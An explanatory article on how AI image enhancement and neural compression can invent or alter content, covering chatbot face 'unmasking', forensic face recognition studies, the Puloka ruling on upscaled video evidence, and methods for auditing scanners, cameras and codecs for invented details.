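In the summer of 2025, several YouTube creators noticed that their Shorts, the platform's brief vertical videos, showed smoother skin, sharper folds in clothing and ears that sometimes looked warped. The musicians Rhett Shull and Rick Beato compared the published versions with their own files or with copies on other platforms. YouTube had not told them it was changing the videos.

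In August, YouTube's creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, confirmed that the company was running an experiment on some Shorts. He said the experiment used traditional machine learning to reduce blur and noise during processing, much as a modern phone does when recording video, and did not involve generative AI or upscaling.

By that account the process didn't add pixels. But whether a method is traditional or generative is a poor guide to whether a picture stays accurate, as the older moon modes on phones suggest. The comparison with phones also leaves out who chooses the processing. Phone owners can at least pick a different camera app, whereas YouTube altered videos after their makers had approved them.

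The creators noticed the changes because they knew what they had uploaded. Viewers saw only the processed version, and Shull worried that his audience would think he had used AI himself. His fear was reasonable because Hofer and Böhme's participants tended to suspect deliberate editing when a codec had changed a picture. The public evidence is mainly side-by-side comparisons of smoothing and sharpening, so it doesn't establish how often the processing changed what a video showed.

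YouTube was more open that October, when it announced automatic AI upscaling for videos uploaded in low resolution. It promised to keep the original files, label the upscaled versions and let creators opt out.

### Unmasked faces and a misidentified publisher

Anyone with a chatbot can now enhance a picture of a suspect. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) describes two cases. In one, a widely shared photo of the suspect in the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk turned out to be an enhanced version of a grainy surveillance image, with facial features that were "almost entirely fabricated".

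In January 2026 a masked US immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minneapolis. Social media users asked the chatbot Grok to remove the mask from a picture of the agent. Grok had no other information about the face, so it generated a plausible nose, mouth and chin. According to Cooper and Farid, the resulting image led people to identify the agent as Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who had nothing to do with the shooting.

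Cooper and Farid then tested how well such faces match the real person. They used ArcFace, a face recognition network that scores the similarity of two faces from −1 to 1. Two ordinary photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of different people of the same gender and race scored 0.04. When the researchers cut off the lower half of a face and had a chatbot restore it, the restored faces scored an average of 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini.

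They also had ChatGPT and Gemini remove real masks from photographs of 91 US senators, and compared the results with official portraits. Recognition software needs a minimum score for declaring a match. A low minimum matches more strangers, while a high one misses more of the right people:

| Share of strangers who match | Wrong matches in a database of a million | Unmasked senators who fail to match themselves |
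|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 28.6% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 52.3% |

The figures in the middle column are multiples of those in the first. They would probably be lower for a database of mixed gender and race, because the strangers in the test resembled each other in both. Given two ordinary photographs of the same person, the software almost never missed a match, even at the strictest setting.

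Results also vary by chance. ChatGPT produced 100 unmasked versions of one senator, which scored between 0.29 and 0.54. The strictest setting in the table requires a score of at least about 0.42 for a match, so the same photograph would match or fail depending on which version the user got. Senators may be an easy case, since the models were probably trained on many pictures of them.

The unmasked faces still scored far above strangers, as expected, since the eyes and forehead were real. Cooper and Farid don't report how the masked photographs would have scored without restoration, so it's unclear whether the invented half helped or hindered the software. The case against showing such a face to the public is stronger, because people who look at a complete face have no way to give the real eyes more weight than the invented mouth.

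### Sharper faces and worse recognition

Police could in principle enhance a face before searching a database for it. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, tested whether restoration helps. Recognition software compared a source photograph with a lineup of six others, one of the same person and five of look-alikes. The software passed if it ranked the right person as the closest match, which it would do one time in six by guessing.

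The researchers put the six lineup photographs through programs that turn a face towards the camera, and in some runs also through CodeFormer, which sharpens faces:

| Treatment of the lineup | Correct with ArcFace | Correct with FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| NextFace, which builds a 3D model of the face | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| CFR-GAN, a generative network | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| CFR-GAN, then CodeFormer | 77.8% | 68.7% |

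Every treatment reduced accuracy, although Norman and Farid write that the programs improved visual quality. With FaceNet, the last treatment corrected 42.1% of the failed lineups but caused 21.5% of the successful ones to fail by ranking a look-alike above the right person. Accuracy fell overall because far more lineups had succeeded than failed before treatment.

Norman and Farid argue that restoration helps if it is applied selectively. They trained a classifier to predict which lineups would fail, and report that restoring only those raised ArcFace's accuracy to 92.8%. That figure looks too optimistic, because it is what restoration would achieve if someone knew exactly which lineups had failed. In the classifier's own test, on about 49,000 images, restoration corrected 221 failures and caused 31 new ones, a net gain of about 0.4 percentage points.

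The study also differs from police work in that most of the photographs showed celebrities, and the researchers restored the lineup images but not the source photograph. An investigator would enhance the picture from the crime scene.

*Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that a diffusion model raised recognition accuracy by 55.4 percentage points on good photographs that the researchers had deliberately degraded. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) found that the super-resolution methods of the time often made recognition slightly worse on real surveillance images.

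Differences in the starting image quality may explain part of the disagreement. If a picture is so poor that recognition nearly always fails, enhancement can hardly make it worse. Artificially degraded images also tend to resemble an upscaler's training data more closely than real footage does. A police force would need to test its own tool on its own kind of footage before relying on either result.

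*Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing*, forensic guidance published by the US standards institute NIST in January 2026, describes a search with an original security camera image that returned the right person's mugshot, though with a low score. After a generative tool sharpened the image, the right person no longer appeared in the results. The tool had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the eyes. The guidance advises "extreme caution" with such tools and requires examiners to compare any candidate with the original image.

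### State of Washington v. Puloka

The first prominent court ruling on AI-enhanced video concerned footage that the defence, not the police, had upscaled. In 2021 Joshua Puloka shot and killed three people outside a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington. A bystander filmed about ten seconds of it on an iPhone and shared the clip on Snapchat. Puloka claimed self-defence, and according to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, his lawyers wanted to use the video to show that he had tried to calm the situation.

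The clip had low resolution and a lot of motion blur. The defence hired Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker, who processed it with Topaz Video AI and then with Adobe Premiere Pro. He testified that Topaz added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reports that he enhanced seven videos in total.

Racherbaeumer acknowledged that he had no forensic training. He didn't know what videos Topaz had trained its models on or whether those models used generative AI, and he agreed that the algorithms were opaque and proprietary.

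The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about equally often for each side in earlier cases. He made several objections:

- The enhanced frames had about 16 times as many pixels as the originals.
- Objects had changed shape and colour.
- The program had added information that was not in the original and removed information that was.
- Nobody could any longer tell which frames the phone had stored in full and which it had stored as changes from other frames.

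The last point matters because video compression saves only some frames as complete pictures. It predicts the others from neighbouring frames and stores corrections. An analyst who wants to know whether a hand really moved at a certain moment needs to know how much of that frame was predicted, and the block patterns that Topaz smoothed away help show this.

Fredericks contrasted the program with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic enlargement, which forensic analysts have used for decades and can reproduce in different programs. He also cited the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, an association of forensic practitioners that publishes guidance. The group warns that machine learning methods can make it hard to identify and repeat the steps applied to an image.

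Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024. Washington courts apply the *Frye* test, from a 1923 federal case, which requires whoever offers evidence based on a new scientific technique to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. The defence could point to wide use of the Topaz method in film and video production, but McCullough decided that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not reviewed the method, could not reproduce it and did not generally accept it.

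McCullough also relied on ordinary rules of evidence. Resch quotes his ruling that the enhanced video "does not show with integrity what actually happened" and uses "opaque methods" to represent what the model "thinks" should be there. He expected that the video would confuse the issues and could lead to a "time-consuming trial within a trial" about the software (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible*, 2024).

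The exclusion harmed the defence less than it might have, because the original clip remained available and another defence expert could work from it. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* notes that this mattered to the judge. The jury saw the original and convicted Puloka in May 2024. In June he received a life sentence without parole.

McCullough's conclusion seems right, but the factor of 16, which nearly every account of the case repeats, is the weakest argument for it. Bicubic enlargement to the same size would also create 15 of every 16 pixels, and Fredericks considers that method acceptable. The source of the new values is what matters, and the changed shapes and colours are much better evidence of that.

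Reproducibility does not guarantee accuracy. If a developer published an upscaler's code and weights and fixed its random numbers, every analyst would get exactly the same output. The program would then pass that part of the test, but it could still add a hand movement that never happened. To judge accuracy, a court needs evidence of how often the tool is wrong on comparable footage, which the defence did not offer in *Puloka*.

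### Evidence law since the ruling

A trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, but as of early 2026 Resch knew of no published US decision that had approved video from a generative upscaler as trial evidence. *Court Excludes AI Enhanced Videos From Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but thought courts might accept similar technology as it improves.

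Lawyers can also argue about whether an upscaled video counts as a duplicate. Under US federal rules, courts generally admit a duplicate on the same terms as the original, and a duplicate is defined as something that accurately reproduces the original. Resch argues that a generative upscaler's output is a reconstruction and fails this definition, so the party offering it must show that the method is reliable. This reading seems sensible, since software that replaces part of the record has not reproduced it. The reading also lets the jury see the original without dispute.

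In *Puloka* everyone knew about the enhancement. A party that only suspects enhancement has a harder time challenging the footage, as a recent ruling on deepfakes suggests. In *State v. Amyda*, the defendant argued that a video of a sexual assault could be an AI fabrication. The Iowa Supreme Court allowed the video because the victim had recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the defendant's tattoo, and the defence had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this recording. Brown (2026) explains in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that general examples of deepfake technology were not enough.

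The rule is reasonable, since otherwise a defendant could have any video excluded by mentioning AI. But someone who suspects hidden upscaling would probably need specific evidence too, and good upscalers leave few visible traces. A witness who recognises the room and the people still can't vouch for a small detail, such as whether a blurred object was a phone or a gun.

An Arizona appeals court ordered a new sentencing hearing in a manslaughter case because the judge had relied on an AI-generated video of the dead victim (Bontke, 2026, *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*). The video was openly artificial, so the ruling has little bearing on enhanced recordings.

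US federal courts have considered but not adopted Proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* traces the proposal's history. The judiciary's rules committee published it for comment in August 2025 and sent it back for further study in June 2026. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, thought the rule too broad and the American Bar Association called it redundant.

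As of May 2026, any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In Canada, Ontario was further along. Its Civil Rules Committee had draft rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to release them in November 2026, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

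Rule 707 would not have changed *Puloka* even in a federal court, because the defence called an expert. It would matter more where a police officer without technical training presents an AI result. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no US evidence rule squarely prevents such an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. An officer who reads out a number plate from an upscaled still would be doing much the same, perhaps without realising it.

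### Enhancement for leads

Some investigators would use upscaled footage to find suspects even though they accept that it proves nothing. Police often act on anonymous tips and vague descriptions, and a lead only has to justify a closer look. If that turns up fingerprints or stolen goods, the case no longer depends on the upscaled picture. NIST's guidance is compatible with this, since it permits generative tools for database searches as long as the examiner goes back to the original image.

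Comparing upscaled footage with the original exposes only some errors. A careful examiner can notice if the upscaler has changed the shape of a clearly visible mouth. But if it has turned a smear into one of several details the smear could plausibly show, the original will appear to confirm whichever one the examiner has in mind.

Suppose three characters of a number plate are legible and each of the other three could be one of two characters, such as an 8 or a B. Eight plates then match the blurred image. If the likelier character is right 60% of the time in each position, the likeliest plate is right only about 22% of the time (0.6³). An upscaler shows only that plate, in sharp print. A list of all eight would look far less useful but be a better lead, because it would contain the right plate and officers could compare the registered cars with the model and colour in the video.

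A false lead can also cause harm before a trial. Resch's *Digital Parallel Construction* discusses Nijeer Parks, whom police arrested in 2019 after a face recognition search linked him to an incident at a hotel in Woodbridge, New Jersey, a town he says he has never visited. He went to jail and spent months fighting the charges before they were dismissed. In Florida, a father lost his freedom and $45,000 because of a false face recognition lead, according to Payne (2026) in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. CBS News counts more than a dozen such arrests in recent years in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

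These cases show that officers sometimes treat a lead as stronger evidence than it is, but they concern face recognition, so they don't show how often upscaling misleads the police. Resch points out that once software has identified a suspect, investigators may read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. In Minneapolis, a false picture led people to link a named man to a killing, even though no police force was involved.

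Resch is also concerned that the upscaling may be left out of the record. In a hypothetical example, an officer runs a blurred clip through a consumer program, reads a plate in the result and looks up the owner, but reports only having observed the plate on the footage. The judge who approves a search warrant doesn't learn that a program supplied the characters, and the defence can't challenge a step it doesn't know about. Real cases of this kind would be hard to document because the report wouldn't mention the upscaling.

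The argument for leads therefore holds only if the confirming evidence comes from somewhere other than the footage. That evidence should be strong enough to clear an innocent suspect as well as convict a guilty one. Norman and Farid also recommend that police record which restoration program they used, with what settings and at what point, so that courts can find out. In March 2024, the month of the *Puloka* ruling, Topaz Labs advised against any forensic or legal use of its video software.

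## Testing a device or codec for invented content

In *Puloka*, the defence offered no evidence of how often its upscaler was wrong. A tester can gather such evidence with a known-input test, by giving a device an input whose true content is on record and comparing the output with it. The tester doesn't need access to the software but must plan the test, because a picture with hidden content alteration looks like a correct one.

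### The steps of an audit

1. **State which content must survive.** For an office scanner this might be every digit, decimal point and minus sign. The tester should also decide beforehand how to count failures. A digit can come out correct, unreadable, or sharp but wrong, and only the last of these is hidden alteration.
2. **Build inputs with known content.** A short program can print pages of random digits and save the answers. Random digits give no context from which a person or a text recognition program could guess the right one.
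3. **Run the deployed device in every mode.** A laboratory copy of the software or a single setting isn't enough. Xerox's photocopies were correct while its scans were not, and the two modes that the company recommended as safe had the fault too.
4. **Compare meaning as well as pixels.** A pixel comparison finds the places that differ. Someone then has to decide whether the content has changed.
5. **Repeat after each update.** The old inputs show whether anything has changed. New ones guard against software that works well only on a familiar test page.

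### Five kinds of test

A page or chart with known content can show that an error occurs and roughly how often, as Kriesel's sheet of printed numbers did for the Xerox machines. The tester also has to check the printed sheet, since printers make mistakes too. Standard charts of bars and wedges are better for testing lenses than for testing trained networks, which may have seen the same chart in training.

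A tester can check whether a device invents a detail by removing that detail from the input. If it still appears in the output, the device invented it, and one clear case is enough to prove this. The test with a blurred moon on a monitor worked this way. For text, a tester could shrink pictures of the words "mail" and "mall" until both files contain identical pixel values. If a device turns this file into either word in sharp letters, it has invented the difference between them. Finding no invented detail is much weaker evidence, because the enhancement may not have switched on.

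Near-miss inputs resemble a subject that the device recognises but differ from it in a known way. They show whether the device applies processing meant for that subject to the wrong object, as Xiaomi's Supermoon mode did with the partly eclipsed sun. To test this systematically, a tester could change one property at a time, such as the size of a bright disc, its outline or the darkness of the background, until the mode switches on or off.

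Many phones can save a raw file, which contains the sensor's readings before most of the processing. Comparing it with the finished picture reveals what the processing added, even when the tester has no known original of the scene to check against. But if the raw file shows only a smudge, the comparison can't show what was there. Some phones also merge several frames before they save the raw file, and a phone may turn off its special modes when saving a raw file. The tester should therefore get both files from the same press of the button.

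Recording one scene with several modes, software versions or devices can expose an error even if nobody knows what the scene really contains. If two outputs show different digits, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence because devices may share software or training data. Comparing devices can also help find the cause of an error, as when it ruled out the solar filter during the eclipse.

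Small pixel differences between software versions are normal. Hofer describes how version 6b of libjpeg, a widely used JPEG program, slightly brightened every second column of the compressed colour data, and how version 7 stopped doing this. Treating every such difference as a failure would leave a tester little time to examine the changes that matter.

### Why average scores miss a changed digit

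Developers commonly report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which restates the mean squared error in decibels. With brightness running from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

and a higher value means a closer match. An A4 page at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels. If a swapped digit changes 40 of them from black to white, the error is 40 / 8,700,000 and the PSNR is 53 decibels. Now take a page with every digit correct but with faint grain that puts a typical pixel off by 2%. Its PSNR is only 34 decibels. The first page would need about 87 wrong digits before its score fell that low.

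Scores designed to match human taste have a similar weakness. Sung, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *GLYPH-SR*, note that small text often covers well below 1% of a picture, so damaged characters hardly affect the whole picture's score. They compared nine methods of enlarging street scenes fourfold. In these results, the quality score comes from MUSIQ, a network that rates a picture without comparing it with the original. The text score, F1, combines the share of the original text that a recognition program found with the share of its reading that was correct.

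| Method | Image quality (MUSIQ) | Text (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffBIR | 71.2 | 38.7 |
| GLYPH-SR | 71.0 | 67.5 |
| PiSA-SR | 61.9 | 63.3 |
| StableSR | 24.4 | 59.9 |

DiffBIR had the best image quality of all nine methods and the second-worst text score. StableSR had the worst image quality and the third-best text score, because it left much of the blur in place. A low text score can mean that words were unreadable or false, so the table doesn't show how often DiffBIR invented words. It does show that a buyer who chose by image quality could easily get a poor tool for reading signs.

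### Comparing the content itself

Text recognition software can read the original and the output, and a program can then compare the two readings. *End-to-End Semantic Preservation in Text-Aware Image Compression Systems* (2025) uses this measure:

accuracy = 1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

Here a and b are the two readings, |a| and |b| are their lengths, and lev is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. When a neural codec changed 2264-7668 to 2254-7664, it made two substitutions in nine characters, for an accuracy of 78%. On a page of 2,000 characters, the same two errors would give an accuracy of 99.9%. A tester should therefore list the changed characters as well as the percentage.

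Recognition programs also make mistakes, and their small spacing errors can inflate the edit distance (*Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026). In *TGSR*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the program Qwen2.5-VL-72B to judge whether enlarged text still matched the original. In a check on 271,226 crops, a second program disagreed with Qwen on 5.7% of them. Qwen was right in 85% of the disputed cases, so at least 0.8% of its verdicts were wrong.

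Errors should be much rarer on clean print. But if a scanner changes one digit in 100,000 and the recognition program misreads one in 10,000, there will be ten false alarms for every real error, so someone has to check each mismatch by eye. Hu and colleagues also count unreadable text as hallucinated, which an audit for hidden alteration should not do.

For photographs, an object detector can count the people, vehicles and traffic lights in both versions. Hofer and Böhme tried a more general test, asking ChatGPT to describe image details before and after neural compression. Its description of a church tower no longer mentioned the cross that the codec had removed, but its description of a watch stayed the same although the display had gone blank. They expect programs that look for one kind of object to work better. But such a program finds only what its developers thought of, so a detector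 that counts cars would miss brake lights that had gone dark.

Comparing images by eye covers the widest range of changes, but Hofer and Böhme's participants failed to notice that people had vanished, and their trained labelers often disagreed. At least two people should therefore judge each pair of images. The tester can also plant known changes among the images to estimate how many real ones the judges miss. If the judges find 85 of 100 planted changes, they have probably missed about 15% of the real ones, provided the planted changes are about as hard to see.

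### Scoring hallucination in enlarged images

Two recent methods automate the comparison for super-resolution, and both need the original image. One of them, *Hallucination Score*, gives GPT-4o the low-resolution input, the enlarged output and the original, and has it rate the output from 1 to 5. On 276 outputs that 11 people also rated, GPT-4o's ratings were about as far from the human average as an individual rater's were.

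This score's definition of hallucination makes it poorly suited to finding hidden alteration. A difference from the original counts as hallucination to the extent that a person would recognise it as anomalous or that it changes the meaning of the scene. New texture that nobody would find out of place is acceptable, so the patterned window panes that Bhutani found in a phone's zoom picture could get a good score.

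Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, use questions instead of a single rating:

1. A model that handles both images and text writes questions and short answers about the original, and another set about the enlarged output.
2. For every answer, it calculates the answer's probability with each of the two images.
3. Answers from the original that become less likely with the output indicate lost or altered content.
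4. Answers from the output that are less likely with the original indicate invented content.

Suppose the output shows the number 85 on a sign. If "85" has a probability of 0.9 given the output and 0.01 given the original, the difference between the natural logarithms is 4.5, which strongly suggests that the number was invented. The final score is the sum of the average differences in both directions.

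To test the method, 200 people rated hallucination in 540 images from six generative methods, with the original alongside. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a score put the images in the same order as the people did, and 0 would mean no relation:

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.01 |
| LPIPS, a learned similarity measure | 0.08 |
| PSNR | 0.16 |
| The prompt from *Hallucination Score*, with a smaller model | 0.54 |
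| VHA | 0.62 |
| VHA+, a small network trained to predict VHA | 0.66 |

This is a large improvement, but 0.62 is too low to certify an individual picture. The prompts also allow at most four pieces of text per image, so VHA can't check a page of 500 digits.

A score can also mislead when developers train on it. Ryou and colleagues used VHA+ to fine-tune an enlargement model. The model's VHA+ score improved by 31% on one set of photographs and 34% on another, but its score on the full VHA method improved by only 7% and 5%. Some of the apparent gain probably came from the model learning to score well on VHA+. An auditor should therefore use a measure the developer hasn't trained on.

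### Checking before the original is gone

An encoder could decode its own output, compare it with the original and correct any changes before discarding the original. A scanner that uses symbol matching could do this by subtracting the decoded page from the scanned one. Ordinary scanning noise leaves scattered pixels along the edges of characters, while a swapped digit tends to leave part of a stroke. Where part of a stroke remains, the encoder could store the scanned patch instead of the matched symbol.

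For photographs, Hofer suggests training a network on the labelled dataset of miscompressions to tell harmless distortion from distortion that changes the meaning. Hofer and Böhme describe such detectors as a "safety net at encoding time" that could assign more bits to the affected areas.

Decoding every picture takes extra computing, which is a real drawback for JPEG AI on a phone. The check also covers only the decoder that the encoder tries, and a recipient's device may use a different one. A diffusion decoder can also produce a different picture each time it decodes the same file.

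A camera that enlarges a distant sign has no sharp original to check the result against. Hu and colleagues, most of whom work at Samsung, trained a detector to predict from a diffusion model's internal features which text will come out wrong. Their program makes those areas more like an ordinary enlargement, which leaves doubtful text blurred. The share of recognised text that was correct rose by up to 17.7 percentage points. Leaving doubtful text blurred seems right for a camera, although the detector can still make mistakes.

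### How many clean digits are enough

Suppose a scanner gets 1,000 test digits right. If it changes each digit independently with probability p, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest error rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

For n = 1,000, p is 0.3%. A scanner that passed the test could still make an average of 1.5 errors per 500-digit page.

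Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean digits, or 600 such pages. Even that rate would mean five wrong digits a day in an office that scanned 1,000 pages of this kind. Each error found raises the number of digits required:

| Errors found | To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 | 474,000 |
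| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 | 630,000 |

The choice of digits also matters. If a scanner alters only sixes, a test of 1,000 random digits includes only about 100 that could reveal the fault, and finding no errors does not rule out a 3% error rate for sixes.

These figures are calculated as if errors were independent, but errors often come in groups. With symbol matching, one bad match can change several digits on a page. Hofer reports that the same error appeared on several similar objects in about a third of the miscompressed images at the lower quality and a fifth at the higher.

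A scanner that changes ten digits on one page in 200, and none on the others, has an average error rate of 1 in 10,000 if each page holds 500 digits. If the errors were independent, a test of 30,000 digits would have only a 5% chance of missing them all. But 30,000 digits fill only 60 pages, and there is a 74% chance (0.995⁶⁰) that none of those pages is altered, so the tester would probably declare the scanner safe.

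The remedy is to count pages instead of digits. Sixty clean pages show only that fewer than about 5% of pages contain an error, and 600 clean pages lower that limit to about 0.5%. The pages also have to differ, because some machines repeat their errors. One of Kriesel's scanners made the same errors every time, so scanning a single page 600 times on such a machine would count as one trial.

A full audit quickly becomes large. A scanner with three quality levels, four resolutions, two colour settings and three file formats has 72 combinations, so testing each on 600 pages means 43,200 pages.

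Difficult inputs make it easier to find a fault when the aim isn't to measure its rate. If tiny type raises the error rate to 1 in 100, a test of 300 independent digits has a 95% chance of catching at least one error. The manufacturer can object, as Xerox did, that few customers scan such pages, but an error found this way still proves that the software can replace one digit with another.

### Uncertainty maps and conformal guarantees

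Hospitals and phone owners usually have no true image to compare with the output. Uncertainty methods are designed to mark the doubtful parts without one. The simplest is to run a generative model several times and map where the results differ. Iagaru and colleagues warn that such a map may show hallucinations as reliable if the model's outputs stray from what real images look like.

A more systematic method gives every pixel a range of plausible values. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QUTCC*, train one network to predict any quantile of a pixel's brightness, with the loss

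- q · |x − x̂| if the prediction x̂ is too low
- (1 − q) · |x − x̂| if it is too high

For q = 0.95, the training loss penalizes a prediction that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the network learns a value that the true brightness exceeds only 5% of the time. The predictions for q = 0.05 and q = 0.95 form a 90% interval. The researchers adjust these quantiles on a separate set of images with known originals until the intervals contain the right share of true values. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use known examples to control the average error rate on new ones.

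In one of Ye and colleagues' accelerated MRI scans, the network added a feature absent from the original, and the uncertainty map marked that area as doubtful. This is encouraging, but it is only one example. The guarantee covers 90% of pixels on average, so in an image of 100,000 pixels about 10,000 may fall outside their intervals, and a false vessel could easily lie among them. The researchers also acknowledge that the map may show low uncertainty for rare or unfamiliar cases.

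Intervals can also hide an unlikely alternative. Suppose a smudge is a 6 with probability 0.97 and an 8 with probability 0.03. At every pixel where the two digits differ, the 5% and 95% quantiles both match the 6. A perfect 90% interval would therefore have zero width, even though reconstructing such smudges as a 6 would be wrong three times in 100.

Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, produce a simpler map that divides the picture into trusted and untrusted areas. It works even with a model that users can reach only over the internet. Their method estimates the model's indecision at each pixel, for example from repeated runs, and trusts the pixels below a threshold. Images with known originals set the threshold so that

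E[largest error in the trusted area] ≤ α

where E is the average over images and α is a limit that the user chooses.

The meaning of this guarantee depends on what counts as an error. In one version, people mark the differences that matter, and an image counts as an error if its trusted area contains any of them. An example with α = 0.187 therefore allows nearly one image in five to have such a difference in the area the map presents as reliable. Another version blurs both images before comparing them, which enlarges the trusted area but also hides small changes. If the blur averaged evenly over squares of 64 by 64 pixels, a missing stroke of 20 black pixels would change the average by only 0.5%.

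The calibration images must also be absent from the model's training data, which is hard to ensure if its developers trained it on much of the internet. Adame and colleagues prove that some overlap raises the limit by only a bounded amount. For example, if 100 of 500 calibration images were in the training data, the limit rises from α to at most 1.25α.

Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution*, control the share of badly wrong pixels that the map fails to flag. In tests on video from robotic surgery and examinations of the gut, the measured share was 9.3% to 10.8% for a 10% target and 4.5% to 5.3% for a 5% target. With the 5% target and their basic definition of failure, the maps covered 4% to 10% of the image on average. When they applied the method of Adame and colleagues with the same error threshold, the maps missed almost no badly wrong pixels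 but covered nearly the whole image.

The smaller maps are more practical for a surgeon, but their guarantee is weaker. In the basic setting, a pixel counts as a failure only if its brightness is off by at least about 8% of the full range, so a faint invented vessel might not count. The 5% of failures that the map misses could also all be in the same kind of small structure.

All conformal guarantees depend on new images being of the same kind as the calibration images. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu drew both sets from the same video collections and list this assumption among the limits of their work. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) notes that conformal methods need calibration data from the new situation, which makes them less useful when it first arises. For example, a phone maker that calibrated a moon mode on thousands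 of moon photographs would have no guarantee for photographs of an eclipsed sun.

Iagaru and colleagues avoid some of these assumptions by examining the measurements instead of the network. Their algorithms search a collection of realistic images for pairs that fit the same recorded data, then measure how much the images in each pair differ. The largest difference limits how big a false detail can be, provided that the network's output is realistic and consistent with the data. This method can identify a task as unsafe before anyone chooses a network. It requires an accurate model of how the device records an image and a representative collection of possible originals. If the collection contains no tumours of a certain kind, the calculation can't show that the scanner might miss them.

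### Obstacles to outside testing

An outside tester can seldom feed a file directly into a phone's camera software. The tester has to photograph a print or a screen, which adds reflections, focusing errors and, with a screen, its pixel grid. If the firmware is closed, the tester also can't see which neural networks ran or obtain the intermediate images. An unexpected detail in the output may prove that some component invented it without showing which one.

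A test result is valid only until an update changes the processing. A tester can record a scanner's firmware version, but an online service may change its processing without notice, as YouTube did with Shorts. The only way to detect such a change is to submit the same test files on a schedule and compare the results, though this will miss experiments that the company runs on other people's accounts.

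Features that depend on the scene are even harder to detect. Samsung's moon enhancement runs only when the phone recognises the moon, so a tester who didn't know about it could take hundreds of ordinary pictures without triggering it. A test that finds no invented content covers only the subjects the tester thought to include, and a manufacturer can add another recognised subject at any time.

Complaints about past pictures usually fail because there is no original to compare them with. The encoder discards its input after writing the file, and phones seldom keep the separate frames of a burst. An audit can show that a device can alter content, but not whether it altered a particular photograph two years ago.

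Usually no one is responsible for checking a device or codec for invented content. Compression standards don't specify what an encoder must preserve, so a fully compliant encoder can still change a digit. Regulators oversee medical scanners, but the usual performance tests were not designed to find invented anatomy.

Manufacturers could do most of this testing far more easily than outsiders, because they have the firmware, the list of recognised subjects and the images from every processing stage. But a customer found the Xerox fault after eight years, an anonymous phone owner tested the moon pictures, and musicians noticed the changes to their own videos.

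## Signed originals, labels and legal duties

A person who suspects that a phone altered a photograph usually has no original to compare it with. Some manufacturers now keep a digitally signed early version of the picture, or attach a digitally signed record of how the camera made it.

### What a signature certifies

To sign an image, software reduces it to a short number, the hash, and then transforms the hash with a private key. Anyone can apply the matching public key to the signature and check whether the result equals the hash of the file.

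The 6 and the 8 from the Xerox example show how this works. In this toy version, the hash is the number of black pixels, the private key is 43 and the public key is 7. The software raises a number to the power of the key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77.

| | The 6 | The 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash (black pixels) | 16 | 17 |
| Signature (hash to the power of 43) | 37 | 73 |
| Check (signature to the power of 7) | 16 | 17 |

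If someone replaces the 6 with the 8 after signing, the file has 17 black pixels but the signature still gives 16, so the check fails. If the scanner makes the same swap before signing, it signs the 8 and the check succeeds. Real systems use keys hundreds of digits long and a hash that changes unpredictably when any pixel changes, but they can't detect a swap made before signing either.

If a camera signs an image after its image signal processor has finished, the signature also covers anything the processor added. A false pattern in a window would pass the signature check along with the real wall around it.

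Signing the sensor's readings avoids this, but raw readings must be processed before anyone can view them. PetaPixel's *Apple’s RAW Processing is Finally Evolving After a Decade* (2026) notes that some processing decisions are artistic. Viewers of the finished picture have to trust whoever processed the readings.

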